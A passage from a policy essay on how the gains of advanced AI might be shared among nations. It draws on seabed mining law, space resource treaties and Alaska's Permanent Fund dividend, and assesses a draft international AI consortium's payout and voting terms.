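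Negotiators rewrote these terms in 1994 to persuade industrial countries to join. They dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and released governments from their duty to finance the Enterprise, which would have to start with joint ventures. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. They kept the reserved sites and the principle of common heritage. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention.

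In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state may license mining there unilaterally. Congress had passed a companion tax to set aside money to share with other nations, but it expired in 1990, before any mining took place.

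Developing countries gave up much of their share in 1994, but the country they most wanted as a member still did not join. The Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts but has had no mining royalties to distribute, because commercial mining has not begun under its rules. A leading AI state could similarly negotiate weaker sharing terms in a resource treaty, stay outside it, and then use better machines to start extraction first.

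#### Outer space

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Unlike the seabed convention, the treaty creates no authority to issue licences or collect royalties.

The Outer Space Treaty does not settle who owns material that someone has removed from the Moon or an asteroid. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison is weaker for deposits that do not replenish themselves, since a company that removes all the ice from a lunar crater has taken everything that made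 the crater valuable.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have applied the common heritage principle and required an international regime to govern mining once it became feasible. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not. More than 60 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which state that extracting space resources is not inherently national appropriation. A company with AGI could therefore mine space on a huge scale under its own country's law, and other countries would have no claim to the proceeds.

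Sharing space resources fairly would require a royalty and a formula for dividing it. Governments could agree on these more easily before anyone knew who would do the mining.

### Income without control

People who receive income from a project but have no vote in it depend on others' decisions. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half the money for the yearly dividend that residents receive from the Alaska Permanent Fund. The dividend was $1,022 instead of the expected $2,050 or so. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because the constitution protected the fund's principal but did not guarantee the dividend. Alaskans could at least vote against Walker, but countries that received income from MacAskill's reserve could not vote out the people who controlled it.

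His draft weakens their position further. Its list of major decisions leaves out whether to pay out profits or reinvest them, so the United States could decide this alone and keep all the earnings inside the project for years. It would lose its own dividends too, but it could still benefit from the models. The members could also end a country's good standing, perhaps without giving it a vote.

Money also does not protect people from what the project does with its models. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause distributes profits but leaves control of advanced AI in private hands. The promise in MacAskill's draft that members will not use AI to violate India's sovereignty is probably worth much more to India than $6.30 per person, but India could not enforce it.

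A share of the project's income is valuable even without control over the project. Most people now have no say over AI companies and receive none of their profits, and a legal claim to a share is better than relying on charity. Early payments are especially useful because a government can turn them into assets that the project does not control, such as power stations, trained engineers or a diversified fund held in several countries. A promise of a larger share after AGI leaves recipients with nothing to fall back on if the promise fails.

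Recipients could also vote on a short list of questions without helping to run the project. The consortium could require the consent of a majority of reserve countries before it changed the payout formula, suspended dividends or removed a country's good standing. The United States would keep control over ordinary decisions, so it might accept this more readily than wider voting rights. These votes would protect recipients' income only while the United States obeyed the treaty, so recipients should also want some of the money and equipment to be outside US reach.
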